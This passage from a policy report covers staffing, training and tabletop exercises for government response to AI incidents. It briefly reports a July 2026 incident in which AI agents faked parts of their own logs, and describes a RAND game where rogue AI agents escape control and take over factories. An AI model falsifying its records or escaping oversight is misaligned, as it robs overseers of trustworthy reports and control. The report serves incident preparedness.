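A legal right to borrow someone doesn't guarantee that they will come. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the lending organization may end a loan at any time, although OPM advises 30 days' notice where possible. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that academics can find it hard to get leave for government service even in ordinary times. A university is unlikely to grant leave to much of its AI faculty at once.

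Companies may also refuse to release staff, and sometimes they will be right to. In July, OpenAI's engineers were probably more useful shutting down their own agents than they would have been in a government office. A reserve should ask each employer whether a member is also on the company's own emergency team, and should not count on members who are. Otherwise the reserve, a contractor and the company could all be relying on the same specialist.

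Employers may be more willing to help when the incident involves another company. O'Brien and colleagues suggest tax incentives and public recognition, and point out that staff would gain clearances and crisis experience. Companies may also hope for better relations with the government. That motive is useful, but critics of corporate influence fear it, so lending staff should not earn a company better treatment in contracts or investigations.

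An expert appointment pays an individual at most about $163,000 a year at the 2025 base rate, and only for the time worked. Congress could authorise a higher rate or a capped stipend, which might matter to an independent researcher with no employer to make up the difference. It would matter much less to someone at a frontier company, who might worry more about losing shares or being unable to work on a related project afterwards.

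The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve avoids several of these problems because it contracts with companies. The companies pay their own staff, so nobody needs to waive a salary or obtain a special status. The reserve's ownership test also applies to the company, so a foreign engineer at an eligible European company could presumably help in many cases, while a foreign engineer in California could not join the US reserve that OPM's draft page described.

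In exchange, a government has less control over who comes, because a company can send any of its qualified staff. This matters little for removing ransomware, which thousands of people know how to do, but it matters a great deal when only a few people understand a particular kind of model. The United States could use both approaches, contracting with companies for hands-on work such as containment and appointing academics and non-profit researchers individually to judge what went wrong. Companies would still supply much of the labour, but the people assessing a company's model would be less likely to own shares in that company.

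## What should surge staff be taught before they are called?

An AI researcher who joins a federal response may never have worked in a government chain of command, and the official in charge may not know where an AI model runs or who can switch it off, so researchers and officials need different courses. AI reserves are too new to provide evidence on how to teach and certify people, so that evidence comes from disaster response, the military and laboratory studies.

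### What AI specialists need to learn about government

New federal staff normally receive training in cybersecurity, ethics and the protection of classified information. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which the Institute for Law & AI co-published, warns that surge specialists may need more hands-on training because they cannot spend several weeks settling in. This training would take time and money to develop, so an agency has to start before an incident begins.

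FEMA already teaches the basic chain of command in *IS-0100.c*, an introductory online course on the incident command system. Its five lessons cover an overview of the system, the principles of incident management, the command staff, the heads of the main sections, and how the system applies to the learner. FEMA says learners normally need 75 per cent on the final test to earn credit. An earlier version, *IS-100.A Introduction to Incident Command System, I-100 (Revised IS-100)*, took about three hours. A free four-hour follow-on course for supervisors covers delegation of authority, types of briefing and the handover of command.

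These courses are worth the seven hours they take because they give staff a shared vocabulary, but they are generic. They explain what an operations section does, but not which official in a particular agency may ask a cloud company to shut down a server. Each agency would have to teach that itself.

Specialists, especially contractors, also need to know where advice ends and a government decision begins. A contractor could tell an official that shutting down a server would probably stop an agent but would also disable a hospital's booking system, and the official would then have to choose. The Institute for Law & AI report describes federal guidance that requires an agency's own staff to be able to come up with alternatives, so that officials do not simply approve whatever the expert recommends. Agencies must also closely monitor any contractor who assesses another contractor's work, which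 could happen if the failed model came from a company that sells to the government.

Some habits that are normal in a research laboratory would break the rules on classified material. Researchers discuss puzzling results with colleagues, keep notes on their own laptops and paste text into commercial AI assistants. A course should let them practise using the agency's computers, including moving files between systems in the approved way.

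Staff need similar practice in handling evidence. Before running the model again, a specialist should copy the files and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. The specialist then works only on a duplicate and records everyone who handles the original.

Ethics training should cover conflicts of interest that arise partway through the work, as could have happened to a reservist from OpenAI in July 2026. Reservists should know whom to tell, when to stop and how to hand over their notes without influencing their replacement.

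Surge staff should be taught how to brief officials. Researchers often explain their method before their conclusion, but an official with five minutes needs the conclusion, how sure the specialist is, which decision depends on it and when to expect more. It is more useful to say "The agent probably came from this company, but we have not matched the credentials, and we should know by six" than to go through the logs.

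### What officials need to learn about AI

Civil servants and emergency managers need to know whom to call and what to ask, not how to train a model. Their training should start with how people get access to a model, because that largely determines who can stop the model and who has the records. The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts vary.

| How people use the model | Who can stop it | Who is likely to have records |
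|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own website or app | The developer | The developer |
| Inside another company's product, which sends requests to the developer | The developer can cut off the company; the company can turn off the feature | Both companies |
| On servers rented from a cloud company | The customer or the cloud company, and sometimes the developer | The customer and the cloud company |
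| As a downloaded copy on the user's own machines | Whoever runs that copy | Only that user, if anyone |

The records may include account details, the text people sent, the model's replies, the commands an agent ran and sometimes its written reasoning. Companies may delete some of these on a schedule, so in the first hours officials should ask them to preserve the records. Officials should also ask which records the AI system could not have altered, since the July agents faked parts of their own logs.

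"Switching off" a model can mean blocking an account, withdrawing the model from sale, stopping every job that uses it or locking away its weights. OpenAI used more than one of these measures in July. None of them affects a copy that somebody else has already downloaded.

Officials should expect the first diagnosis to be incomplete. An instructor could give a class only what OpenAI's staff knew on 5 July, when they rebuilt the affected service, and ask for a diagnosis. The instructor could then reveal what the companies learned on 16 and 20 July. This exercise would teach officials to ask what evidence would change a specialist's mind.

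Ordinary AI training for government staff may not cover any of this. The curriculum that the White House ordered in June 2026 is meant to teach national security staff to use AI systems properly, which is different from questioning a developer about a system that has gone wrong. Hiring managers need some of the same knowledge, and the Institute for Law & AI report found that they may not know enough about AI to judge specialists quickly.

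### The NICE framework

Course designers can borrow from the Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, usually called the NICE framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it so that US employers and teachers can describe cyber work in the same terms. *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (NIST, 2026) contains 2,211 short statements of tasks, knowledge and skills. NIST groups these statements into work roles, such as cybercrime investigation, and competency areas. According to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a competency area is a cluster of related knowledge and skills that can help people find gaps in their training.

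AI security has been a competency area in NIST's NICE Framework since March 2024, but at first it had only a title and a description. *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (December 2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. These are useful raw material for training, but far more of them cover what people should know than what they should be able to do.

NIST also changed the description, making it less suited to emergencies. The earlier version, which CISA reproduces, covered defending AI against cyberattacks, keeping it "adequately contained" and countering malicious AI or users. The new version covers understanding AI systems and using them securely. Individual statements may still deal with containment, but a trainer who starts from the description could easily overlook it.

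The Institute for Law & AI report describes a single AI security area as too broad for choosing people in a crisis and proposes eight categories of talent instead. NICE is probably better for setting a minimum standard for officials and general cyber staff, and it could also help teach specialists about evidence. According to NIST's *Change Logs* and the notes to the December version, the FBI led a revision of the digital evidence role that NIST published in March 2025, then helped revise the cybercrime investigation role. For the cybercrime investigation role, NIST matched each task to the knowledge and skills it requires, which course designers can use as an outline. NIST has said that it may need to add AI to existing work roles or write new ones.

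### Certifying people by what they can do

People can attend every lesson and still be unable to do the job. FEMA's *National Incident Management System Guideline for the National Qualification System* (2017) therefore recommends certifying emergency staff mainly on observed performance. The usual process is:

1. The agency gives the trainee a position task book, which lists the tasks that one particular job requires.
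2. A coach helps the trainee learn them.
3. An evaluator watches the trainee perform each task, then initials and dates it.
4. A final evaluator, who is generally qualified in the same job, signs the completed book.
5. A review board checks the book and the trainee's other qualifications.
6. An official decides whether to certify the trainee.

Coaching and evaluating are separate jobs. A coach helps a trainee build skills, and an evaluator verifies them (FEMA, 2020). Under the task book that FEMA (2018) published for emergency operations centres, evaluators also write a record after each period of observation. A trainee whose tasks have all been initialled may still not be certified, because the Department of the Interior's *Incident Qualifications* requires the certifying official to judge personally whether the trainee could do the job in a real incident.

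Courses are still part of this system. An emergency medical technician, for example, must take FEMA's introductions to incident command, the national incident management system and the national response framework, but taking these courses is only one of the requirements.

A task book for an AI reservist might include copying a model's logs without changing them, explaining an uncertain finding to an official, and refusing an instruction from someone without authority to give it. Few trainees would get the chance to do these tasks in a real AI incident. FEMA lets agencies accept some tasks performed in exercises that simulate the conditions of a real incident. The agency should mark in the task book which tasks qualify. Joint exercises could therefore count towards certification.

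Agencies can also give credit for earlier training and experience, so a leading researcher would not need training in how to test a model. They can add an endorsement for special skills to an existing job. This might suit a cyber responder who has learned to investigate AI agents, and might work better than creating a new job title.

An AI reserve would have trouble finding evaluators. Agencies are often short of them, so FEMA lets supervisors sign off on tasks even when the supervisors aren't qualified in the trainee's job. An emergency manager could judge whether an AI specialist briefed clearly and followed orders, but not whether the specialist had read the logs correctly. Some tasks would therefore need two evaluators, one from government and one with technical knowledge. The reserve would also need to check its qualification paperwork, since GAO has found FEMA's qualification labels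 unreliable.

FEMA's time limits look too long for AI. Trainees generally have five years to finish a task book. Once certified, they typically have to perform the job at least once every five years or become trainees again. Agencies may set shorter periods, and an AI reserve should, because AI changes, and people forget their training, in much less than five years.

### How fast unused skills fade

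*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, gives the most recent estimates of skill loss. For each month without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary), while speed and measures that mixed speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06. Half the improvement from training was gone after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 11 months for mixed measures and 13 months for speed.

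If accuracy kept falling by 0.08 standard deviations a month, it would fall by 0.96 standard deviations in a year. Assuming scores are normally distributed, someone who was average straight after training would then do worse than about five in six newly trained people, and would be poorly prepared to handle evidence. But the meta-analysis covered skills with a physical component, so it is only an analogy for reading logs or following a reporting chain.

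Mental skills may fade more than physical ones. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles and found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. Accuracy suffered about three times as much as speed. The paper's summary gives a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, but its detailed results show about 1.3, from only three data points. The average loss was about 1.5 after one to two weeks but only 0.65 after one to three months, presumably because the studies tested different tasks. Since 88 per cent of the data came from laboratories, these figures are a rough guide at best.

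A US Army study, *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994), is closer to the situation of reservists. It tested volunteers who had left active duty between seven months and more than ten years earlier. After five days of retraining, 75 per cent of the combat engineers who had served a full tour reached the required score on a knowledge test, compared with 53 per cent of those who had only completed initial training. Aptitude mattered more, with 93 per cent of those in the upper half on the military's entrance test reaching the standard, against 47 per cent of the rest. The length of time since leaving active duty made no consistent difference.

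The Army result suggests that people can quickly recover skills they once knew well. Surge staff still need refreshers, because an AI incident might be over before they could finish five days of retraining. Wisher and colleagues also limit their findings to procedural skills. They cite earlier research in which soldiers who understood how a communications network worked were better at remembering how to operate it. Training for an AI reserve should likewise explain the reasons for its rules. For example, staff who know that a restart can destroy evidence have less to memorise than staff following a checklist.

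AI specialists practise their technical skills at work every day but rarely use government procedures, so their refreshers should concentrate on those procedures. Officials need refreshers on the technical material instead. The research does not establish an ideal interval for either group, but a short check every six months and a longer session every year would be a sensible starting point. A reserve would have to protect the funding for these refreshers. In 1990, GAO found that the Army gave low priority and limited funding to training its Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of former soldiers, and had trained only a small percentage of them in the preceding years.

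### An illustration for one AI specialist

Suppose a university researcher who tests models for hidden backdoors joins a reserve. The timetable below is invented, and no agency has tested it. It assumes she already has a clearance and needs no technical training.

| Initial course | Hours | What an evaluator watches her do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident command, using FEMA's two courses and an hour on the agency's own structure | 8 | Identify her supervisor and the official who can approve a shutdown |
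| Legal limits and ethics | 5 | Give advice without making the decision; report a conflict of interest |
| Classified material and agency computers | 5 | Log in and move a file by the approved route |
| Evidence | 8 | Copy a log, record its hash and hand it over |
| Briefing officials | 6 | Explain an uncertain finding in five minutes |
| A practice case combining all of these | 8 | Complete the tasks in order while the facts change |
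| **Total** | **40** | |

The course would take five working days, half the ten days a year that Michigan asks of its cyber volunteers. The practice case is the most important part because it would test whether a trainee can still follow the evidence rules when an official is demanding an answer.

Six months later, she would spend an hour logging in, copying a file and confirming her contacts. The yearly refresher would take eight hours, starting with the main tasks, which she would repeat without help so that the trainers could see what she had forgotten before they retaught it. They would spend the next few hours on those weaknesses and on changes to the law, the agency's systems and its contacts. In the afternoon she would work through a new case. The reserve could use the scores from the unaided test to measure how fast its own staff lose these skills, and adjust the time between sessions.

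When the agency calls her up, the first-day briefing would last 90 minutes:

- 20 minutes on what has happened and what remains uncertain
- 15 minutes on checking her conflicts of interest against the companies now involved
- 10 minutes on her supervisor, her authority and the reporting times
- 25 minutes on getting into the building's systems and finding the files
- 10 minutes on which evidence she must not touch
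- 10 minutes on her first task and its deadline

If the company under investigation turned out to fund her laboratory, the conflict check would stop the briefing before she saw any files.

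## How is a tabletop exercise for an AI incident designed and run?

In a tabletop exercise, an AI specialist, a government official, staff from a cloud company and a developer's lawyers can talk through an invented incident to find out whether they would agree on what to do next. A course can't show them this, though it can teach the specialist skills such as copying a log or briefing an official. Most of the evidence on how to run these exercises comes from disaster response, medicine and cybersecurity teaching.

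### The exercise cycle

US emergency planners have a common method in FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which covers every kind of exercise. For a tabletop, it comes down to eight steps:

1. **Set objectives.** Senior leaders choose priorities, and planners turn them into a few measurable objectives with time limits.
2. **Choose players.** Planners decide which organisations and which job holders have to take part.
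3. **Write the scenario and injects.** These come after the objectives and must give players a chance to meet them.
4. **Run and observe.** A facilitator leads the discussion while evaluators take notes.
5. **Debrief.** Players immediately discuss what went well and badly, in a meeting called a hotwash. Facilitators and evaluators then hold their own meeting.
6. **Write the after-action report.** Evaluators compare what players did with what the plans required, and look for causes.
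7. **Assign corrections.** The organisations agree who will fix each problem and by when.
8. **Test again.** A later exercise checks whether the corrections work.

The EU's cybersecurity agency published a similar method in February 2026. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Romano, 2026) lists six phases: initiation, design, preparation, execution, evaluation and follow-up. US and European agencies could therefore plan a joint AI exercise without first agreeing on a method.

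Planners design the exercise during and between a series of meetings, which they can combine if the exercise is small. They normally don't play, because they already know the scenario. This is a problem for AI incidents, since the few people who can write a realistic scenario may also be the ones who need the practice. FEMA allows people to both plan and play when resources are short, provided they don't share the details. Borrowing a scenario writer from a university or company that isn't taking part would be safer.

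### Setting the scope

If planners start with an exciting story and add objectives later, the exercise can miss what trainees need to learn. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues ran 25 exercises for 743 trainees, mostly university students, between October 2024 and March 2026. Their paper, *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026), reports that when designers relied on intuition, their exercises tended to cover topics that interested the designers rather than gaps in trainees' knowledge. For an AI exercise, the July 2026 incident is a better starting point than an invented story because it showed where coordination failed.

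In June 2024, CISA used its public-private partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, to run the first US government tabletop with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. The organisers kept the scope fairly narrow, with one kind of incident and one main problem: how government and industry would coordinate their response. Even so, 50 people sharing four hours would have less than five minutes each to speak, so an exercise that needs firm decisions should have fewer players.

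Planners also need to decide what kind of tabletop to run. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, reviewed 13 medical studies and found three kinds. Two studies had individuals practise rules for sorting casualties, seven trained teams to make decisions, and four tested coordination between organisations. The reviewers criticise FEMA's method for treating all tabletops as one type, although each kind needs its own facilitators and measures. Their categories are provisional, but the distinction is useful because testing whether a specialist can explain a log requires a different exercise from testing whether three companies and two agencies can work together.

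### A four-hour example

The exercise below tests coordination between organisations. It is invented, and no agency has run it.

In the scenario, a cloud company tells the federal cyber agency at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday that it has found an AI agent running on rented servers. The customer whose account paid for the servers says it never started the agent. The underlying model belongs to a large US developer. The agent has also reached the ordering system of a company that supplies dialysis fluid to 60 hospitals. The writers leave out how the agent got in because players don't need to know.

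The exercise has three objectives:

1. Name one official to lead the response within 30 minutes of the first report, and identify the legal power or agreement behind each request to a company.
2. Within 30 minutes of finding a gap in the agency's skills, decide whether to activate the reserve, and check each candidate for conflicts of interest before assigning work.
3. Before the discussion ends, write a one-page report for leaders that separates confirmed facts from unconfirmed ones and gives the time of the next update.

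Fifteen people play. Five come from the cyber agency: the duty manager, the official who can activate the reserve, a lawyer, an ethics officer and a press officer. The health department sends two officials. The cloud company, the developer and the supplier each send a manager and a lawyer. The other two players are reservists.

Company staff should play their own companies if possible, because an official playing a developer's lawyer can only guess what that lawyer would refuse. A company may send someone who promises more help than it would give in a real incident. Planners can reduce this risk by asking each company to bring its written policy on sharing logs. FEMA also recommends a written agreement on how far each organisation will take part.

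Some of the fifteen participants would say little in a single large discussion. Vykopal and colleagues found that teams of two or three worked well for their students, and that larger groups often left some people disengaged. An exercise for officials needs more organisations in the room than one for students, so a compromise is to have groups of three discuss each inject for five minutes before the whole table makes a decision.

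| Time from start | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Briefing on roles, rules and what is simulated |
| 0:15–0:45 | Opening scenario and inject 1 |
| 0:45–1:15 | Inject 2 |
| 1:15–1:45 | Inject 3 |
| 1:45–2:00 | Break |
| 2:00–2:30 | Inject 4 |
| 2:30–2:55 | Inject 5 |
| 2:55–3:05 | Players fill in feedback forms on their own |
| 3:05–3:50 | Hotwash |
| 3:50–4:00 | Players agree who will fix anything that cannot wait |

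More than an hour is set aside afterwards for feedback and discussion. Students in Vykopal and colleagues' exercises consistently wanted more time for debriefing than they got. Participants fill in the feedback forms before the discussion so that junior staff can record a problem before their managers start explaining it.

### The five injects

Each inject gives players a reason to disagree and too little information to be certain.

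| Inject | Decision it should force | What observers score |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflicting reports.** The cloud company says the agent stopped at 6 a.m. The supplier says somebody changed hospital orders at 7.30. | Whether to treat the incident as over, and who leads | Players record both reports, ask what would settle the matter and name a leader within 30 minutes |
| **A slow developer.** Its lawyer offers to share logs after an internal review, in about five days. | What to request now, and on what authority | Players ask the developer to preserve the logs, request the most urgent ones and identify a legal power or admit they have none |
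| **A reservist with a conflict.** The agency's only AI analyst is unavailable. The best match in the reserve works for the developer and owns its shares. A university researcher could start tomorrow. | Whether to call up either person, and for what work | Somebody checks for conflicts before either person sees a file, and a named official records the decision |
| **A costly shutdown.** The supplier says disconnecting its ordering system would delay dialysis fluid from tomorrow. | Whether to disconnect the system, restrict it or leave it running | The official who decides has the authority to do so and first hears from health staff and an AI specialist |
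| **A rumour.** A reporter asks whether the agent caused a patient's death. The White House wants a briefing in 20 minutes. | What to tell leaders and the public | Players finish the one-page report and label the death as unconfirmed |

The writers need to know the truth behind the conflicting reports. In this scenario both reports are correct, because a second copy of the agent is running on servers that the cloud company hasn't checked. Players can discover this by asking the company to search the rest of its servers. If nobody has asked by the break, the facilitator tells the players. FEMA recommends keeping such facts in a "ground truth" document so that facilitators don't contradict one another.

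FEMA also lists what the script should record about each inject, such as its timing, sender, recipient, expected response and related objective. FEMA's list is for exercises in which staff carry out real tasks, but it works for a tabletop too. The entry for the slow developer could look like this:

- **Scenario time:** 9.40 a.m.
- **Sender and recipient:** the developer's lawyer to the agency's lawyer
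- **Delivery:** a printed email marked "exercise"
- **Message:** "We will share relevant logs once our internal review is complete, which we expect to take five days."
- **Expected response:** the agency asks the developer to preserve all logs today and to send the agent's account details within two hours
- **Objective:** 1
- **If players do not respond as expected within 15 minutes:** a developer's engineer mentions that the company will delete its oldest logs at midnight

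The last line is a contingency inject, which gives players another chance to take an important step they missed. Without it, a group that forgot about the logs might spend half an hour arguing about the law and never practise preserving evidence.

The reservist inject has no perfect answer. If players exclude the developer's employee, they lose a day, but if they use her, someone with a financial interest is in charge of interpreting the evidence. They could question her as a company employee about how the model works, and call up the university researcher to assess what she tells them. Letting her start before anyone has checked for a conflict of interest would clearly be a mistake.

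Observers should score whether the person deciding whether to disconnect the supplier had the authority and heard the necessary advice. Scoring the choice itself would be less fair, because the exercise writers invented the facts that would make either option right. FEMA gives evaluators a guide that lists critical tasks and turns them into targets with a quantity and a time limit. In this exercise, one target could be to check two reservists for conflicts within 30 minutes.

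A simple scale would be enough to score each task. Players get 2 points for completing it on time without help, 1 if they are late or need a contingency inject, and 0 if they never do it. Two observers, one who knows emergency management and one who knows AI, should score separately and then compare their scores. They should not add up the points, because a good total could hide a zero for preserving evidence. Their notes should identify players by job and organisation instead of by name, or players may stop admitting what they don't know.

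Feedback forms can't replace this scoring, because players can enjoy the exercise and feel better prepared even if nobody found a legal basis for requesting the logs. In the review by Prashanth and colleagues, 10 of the 13 studies recorded participants' reactions, while 8 measured what people did during the exercise, such as how accurately they sorted casualties.

### From debriefing to corrections

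Suppose the players took 40 minutes to find someone at the developer who could preserve the logs. Evaluators would first reconstruct what happened, including who tried to contact whom and when. They would then look for the cause, and might find that the agency's lawyer had only a sales office number because nobody was assigned to update the contact list, which was two years old.

FEMA wants corrections to be as specific and time-bound as objectives. Telling staff to "communicate better" would leave the list as it was. The duty manager could instead be told to get a 24-hour security contact from each of the five largest developers by 31 January, and to call each number every three months after that. Permanent staff should be responsible for corrections like this, because reservists return to their ordinary jobs the next day.

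A correction can have deadlines and still leave the problem unfixed. FEMA's example of a good correction is a seminar to clear up confusion over who does what after a chemical spill. It gives one date for finishing the plans and another for deciding whom to invite, but none for the seminar itself. Even after the seminar, the agency would have to run another exercise to check whether the confusion had gone.

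The evaluators send their draft report to the participating organisations, which meet to agree on the findings, the corrections, the deadlines and the people responsible. This meeting could be difficult if AI companies took part in the exercise, because a developer may not want a written record of how slowly it would share logs, especially if investigators or people suing it might obtain a copy. Planners should therefore agree before the exercise on what the report will attribute to each company and who will receive it.

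The paperwork also takes time. In a June 2026 Federal Register notice, FEMA estimated that state, local and tribal governments would spend 14,458 hours a year on 471 submissions of its exercise forms, or about 31 hours each. The estimate covers after-action reports and two kinds of planning form, so a report alone could take more or less. Some FEMA grants require these documents. An agency that budgets only for the four-hour exercise itself will probably not finish the other work needed to make it useful.

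The next exercise should test the same decision with a different story, because players who remember that the developer's lawyer stalled will have an answer ready for the same inject. For example, a cloud company could demand a court order, which would test whether the agency has learned to get evidence preserved no matter who holds it.

### What a tabletop cannot test

A tabletop takes place in an "informal, stress-free environment", according to CISA's handbook for exercise planners (2023). This helps participants admit they don't know who is in charge, but it reveals much less about how they would behave in the middle of the night, after a full day's work, with several people calling at once.

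Talking also makes difficult tasks look easy. A player can say "we'd isolate the servers", but the exercise can't show whether the cloud company would answer the phone, find the right servers or isolate them without disconnecting other customers. It also can't show whether a reservist could open the evidence files on a government computer.

FEMA recommends choosing the type of exercise by its purpose. A discussion works for reviewing a new plan, but testing whether staff can carry out a plan requires them to do some of the work. A functional exercise would suit an agency that has agreed on who requests logs and wants to know whether its duty staff can get them. Exercise staff in a separate room would play the developer, the hospitals and the press by telephone and email. The duty manager would have to find the number, send the request and track the replies in real time.

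A full-scale exercise is necessary to test things that depend on people and equipment moving, such as whether two reservists can reach a secure room, log in, copy evidence and hand it to the next shift. The organisers should use copies of systems, so that a mistaken shutdown doesn't interrupt a real hospital supplier. They also need a way to stop the exercise if a real emergency begins, since many of the players would have to respond to it.

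A short drill may be enough to check a single task, such as calling reservists. FEMA recommends exercises that become more complex over time, but agencies don't have to go through every type in order. An agency that has a settled plan but doubts its contact list could skip the tabletop and run a drill. An agency with no agreed plan shouldn't start with a full-scale exercise, because it would pay to move dozens of people before finding out that nobody knew who was in charge.

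### Software for running exercises

Software can take over some of the facilitator's routine work. The platform that Vykopal and colleagues used sends players an inject at a set time or when they complete a particular action, and records what each team does. Players can use a simulated email account, web browser or firewall. In the hospital example, the platform could send the lawyer's refusal as soon as a team asked for the logs, and record how long the team took to ask for the logs to be preserved.

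An exercise can stall if players never take the expected action. This happened when designers treated an action as obvious and trainees missed it. The designers had to start planning for what would happen if players did something else, rather than thinking only about the story. Contingency injects serve a similar purpose.

The platform can run up to 100 teams at once, but when several teams needed an instructor's judgement at the same time, some had to wait. Fully automatic exercises avoid this delay, but they mostly limit designers to tasks a computer can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. They also have no facilitator to challenge an early consensus and lead the debriefing. They would therefore be a poor fit for the reservist inject, where the players' reasons matter more than which person they choose.

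Less experienced facilitators can run a technically sound exercise with the platform, but they may follow the screen and miss what is happening in the room. Somebody still has to judge whether a quiet group is stuck or thinking. These findings come from questionnaires completed by trainees, most of them students, and from discussions among eight instructors. Senior officials from rival organisations might need more help from a facilitator.

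### Generative AI for writing exercises

Generative AI could reduce the work of writing exercises, which matters most to governments with few staff. The non-profit Center for Internet Security, in a paper for US state and local governments (CIS, 2025), concludes that AI can produce scenarios faster and tailor them more closely, but that users have to supply detailed data and instructions. Without those details, a request for "a rogue AI exercise" would probably produce a plausible scenario that puts the wrong agencies in charge.

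The clearest measurements of AI-drafted scenarios come from medicine. In *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty...*, Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 draft ten scenarios with 62 simulated patients. Two trained raters gave the drafts a median score of 78.5 out of 100, compared with 94 for two existing scenarios. After people revised the drafts, the median rose to 94. Each draft took less than a minute to generate and cost about four cents, while reviewers spent a median of 25 minutes on each.

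The result supports using AI for first drafts, but it doesn't show that the finished exercises were equally good. The scoring method covered areas such as learning objectives, consistency and debriefing, but not surge capacity, the use of scarce resources or how teams behave in a crisis, which are central to an exercise for surge staff. The raters' own comments guided the revisions, so scores were likely to rise afterwards. The study didn't time people writing scenarios from scratch, so it doesn't show how much work AI saved. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably need fewer corrections.

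Vykopal and colleagues found AI useful for narrower jobs. It produced variations on injects, spotted gaps in the sequence of expected actions and rewrote emails so that each character kept a consistent voice. People still had to decide what the exercise should achieve, whether the sequence made sense and whether it was too hard for the trainees. The team is also trying out AI that proposes marks for an instructor to confirm or change. Early experience suggests this saves a lot of time.

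An exercise with dozens of messages is particularly hard to keep consistent. If one email gives the time of the break-in as 6 a.m. and another as 7 a.m., players may waste time investigating a typing error. Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, addresses this by defining the events, evidence and tasks in a structured model, then having a language model write selected text from it. Härer tried the method on a ransomware exercise with eight events, six pieces of evidence and 12 tasks for learners. The exercise ran in the training software, which shows that the method works technically but not that people learn more from it.

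Exercise writers can also automate the scenario's structure. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) proposes combining interchangeable parts of a computer network in different layouts, so that repeated exercises differ in more than their wording. An agency could discuss a scenario in a paper tabletop first and later have technical staff work through the same scenario on a simulated network.

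Reviewing a draft in small pieces makes errors easier to catch. *From prompt to platform* describes a tool for healthcare training that writes one short section at a time, so that teachers can correct each section before moving on. *A guide to prompt design*, also for healthcare trainers, says that human review is essential and that even careful instructions can produce inaccurate or biased material.

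For the hospital example, planners could write the objectives, the ground truth and the five decisions themselves, then ask AI to draft the lawyer's email and the reporter's questions. An agency lawyer should check every claim about who has the power to do what. A health official should check how soon hospitals would run short of dialysis fluid, because an unrealistic deadline could make the shutdown decision too easy. Planners should use an AI system approved for the agency's sensitive information, because a good exercise script reveals some of the agency's weaknesses.

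## What have AI incident exercises found so far?

Players in several AI incident exercises struggled to work out what they were facing and had to rely on AI companies for the facts. None of the published accounts describes a government calling up surge staff. The exercises were all discussions or games, so they are better evidence of what players thought they would lack than of what would go wrong in a real incident.

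### CISA's two exercises in 2024

CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise with industry at a Microsoft office in Virginia. The law firm Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024) gives the date as 13 June 2024. Participants came from the FBI, the National Security Agency, other parts of government and companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir.

A second exercise tested a draft of CISA's playbook on how government and companies should share information about AI security incidents. The players included AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations that were adding AI to their own systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA's description covers the aims of the two exercises but not the problems players ran into.

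One participant, josephtlucas, has been more open on a personal blog. *Thoughts* praises CISA's work but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve. A large group can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, so the company may decide that sharing is riskier than staying silent. Another channel would not change that. The post also questions whether AI incidents need separate arrangements, since existing cyber procedures might be adaptable. This is one person's impression, but the point about competitors is strong, and a reserve drawn from rival AI companies would have the same difficulty.

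CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It asks AI companies and their customers to voluntarily report what happened, how they noticed it, which systems it affected and what they have done about it. It also encourages them to report suspicious activity before anyone has confirmed an incident.

The playbook was in a weak position by 2026. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that a 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share cyber threat information with the government, and that Congress has kept the law alive through a series of short extensions. Companies can't be sure that the protection will still exist next year. In November 2025 CNAS urged the government to involve AI companies and outside experts in updating CISA's incident playbooks. The playbook also seems to have made little difference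 in July 2026. OpenAI had taken part in the first exercise, but its account of its initial response to the Hugging Face break-in doesn't mention any government team.

### RAND's games about rogue AI agents

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the most senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

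In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The second half takes place a week later, when officials know that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

The players' decisions depended mostly on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. It would have been hard to deter China and seek its help at the same time. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

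All four groups wanted to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Any shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the systems.

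Players also wanted somebody to analyse the AI quickly. Many pointed out that the people able to do this mostly work for private companies. Some suggested a government team, and others suggested a rapid partnership with AI companies. The games support the case for fast access to specialists, but they don't show that a reserve is the best way to get it.

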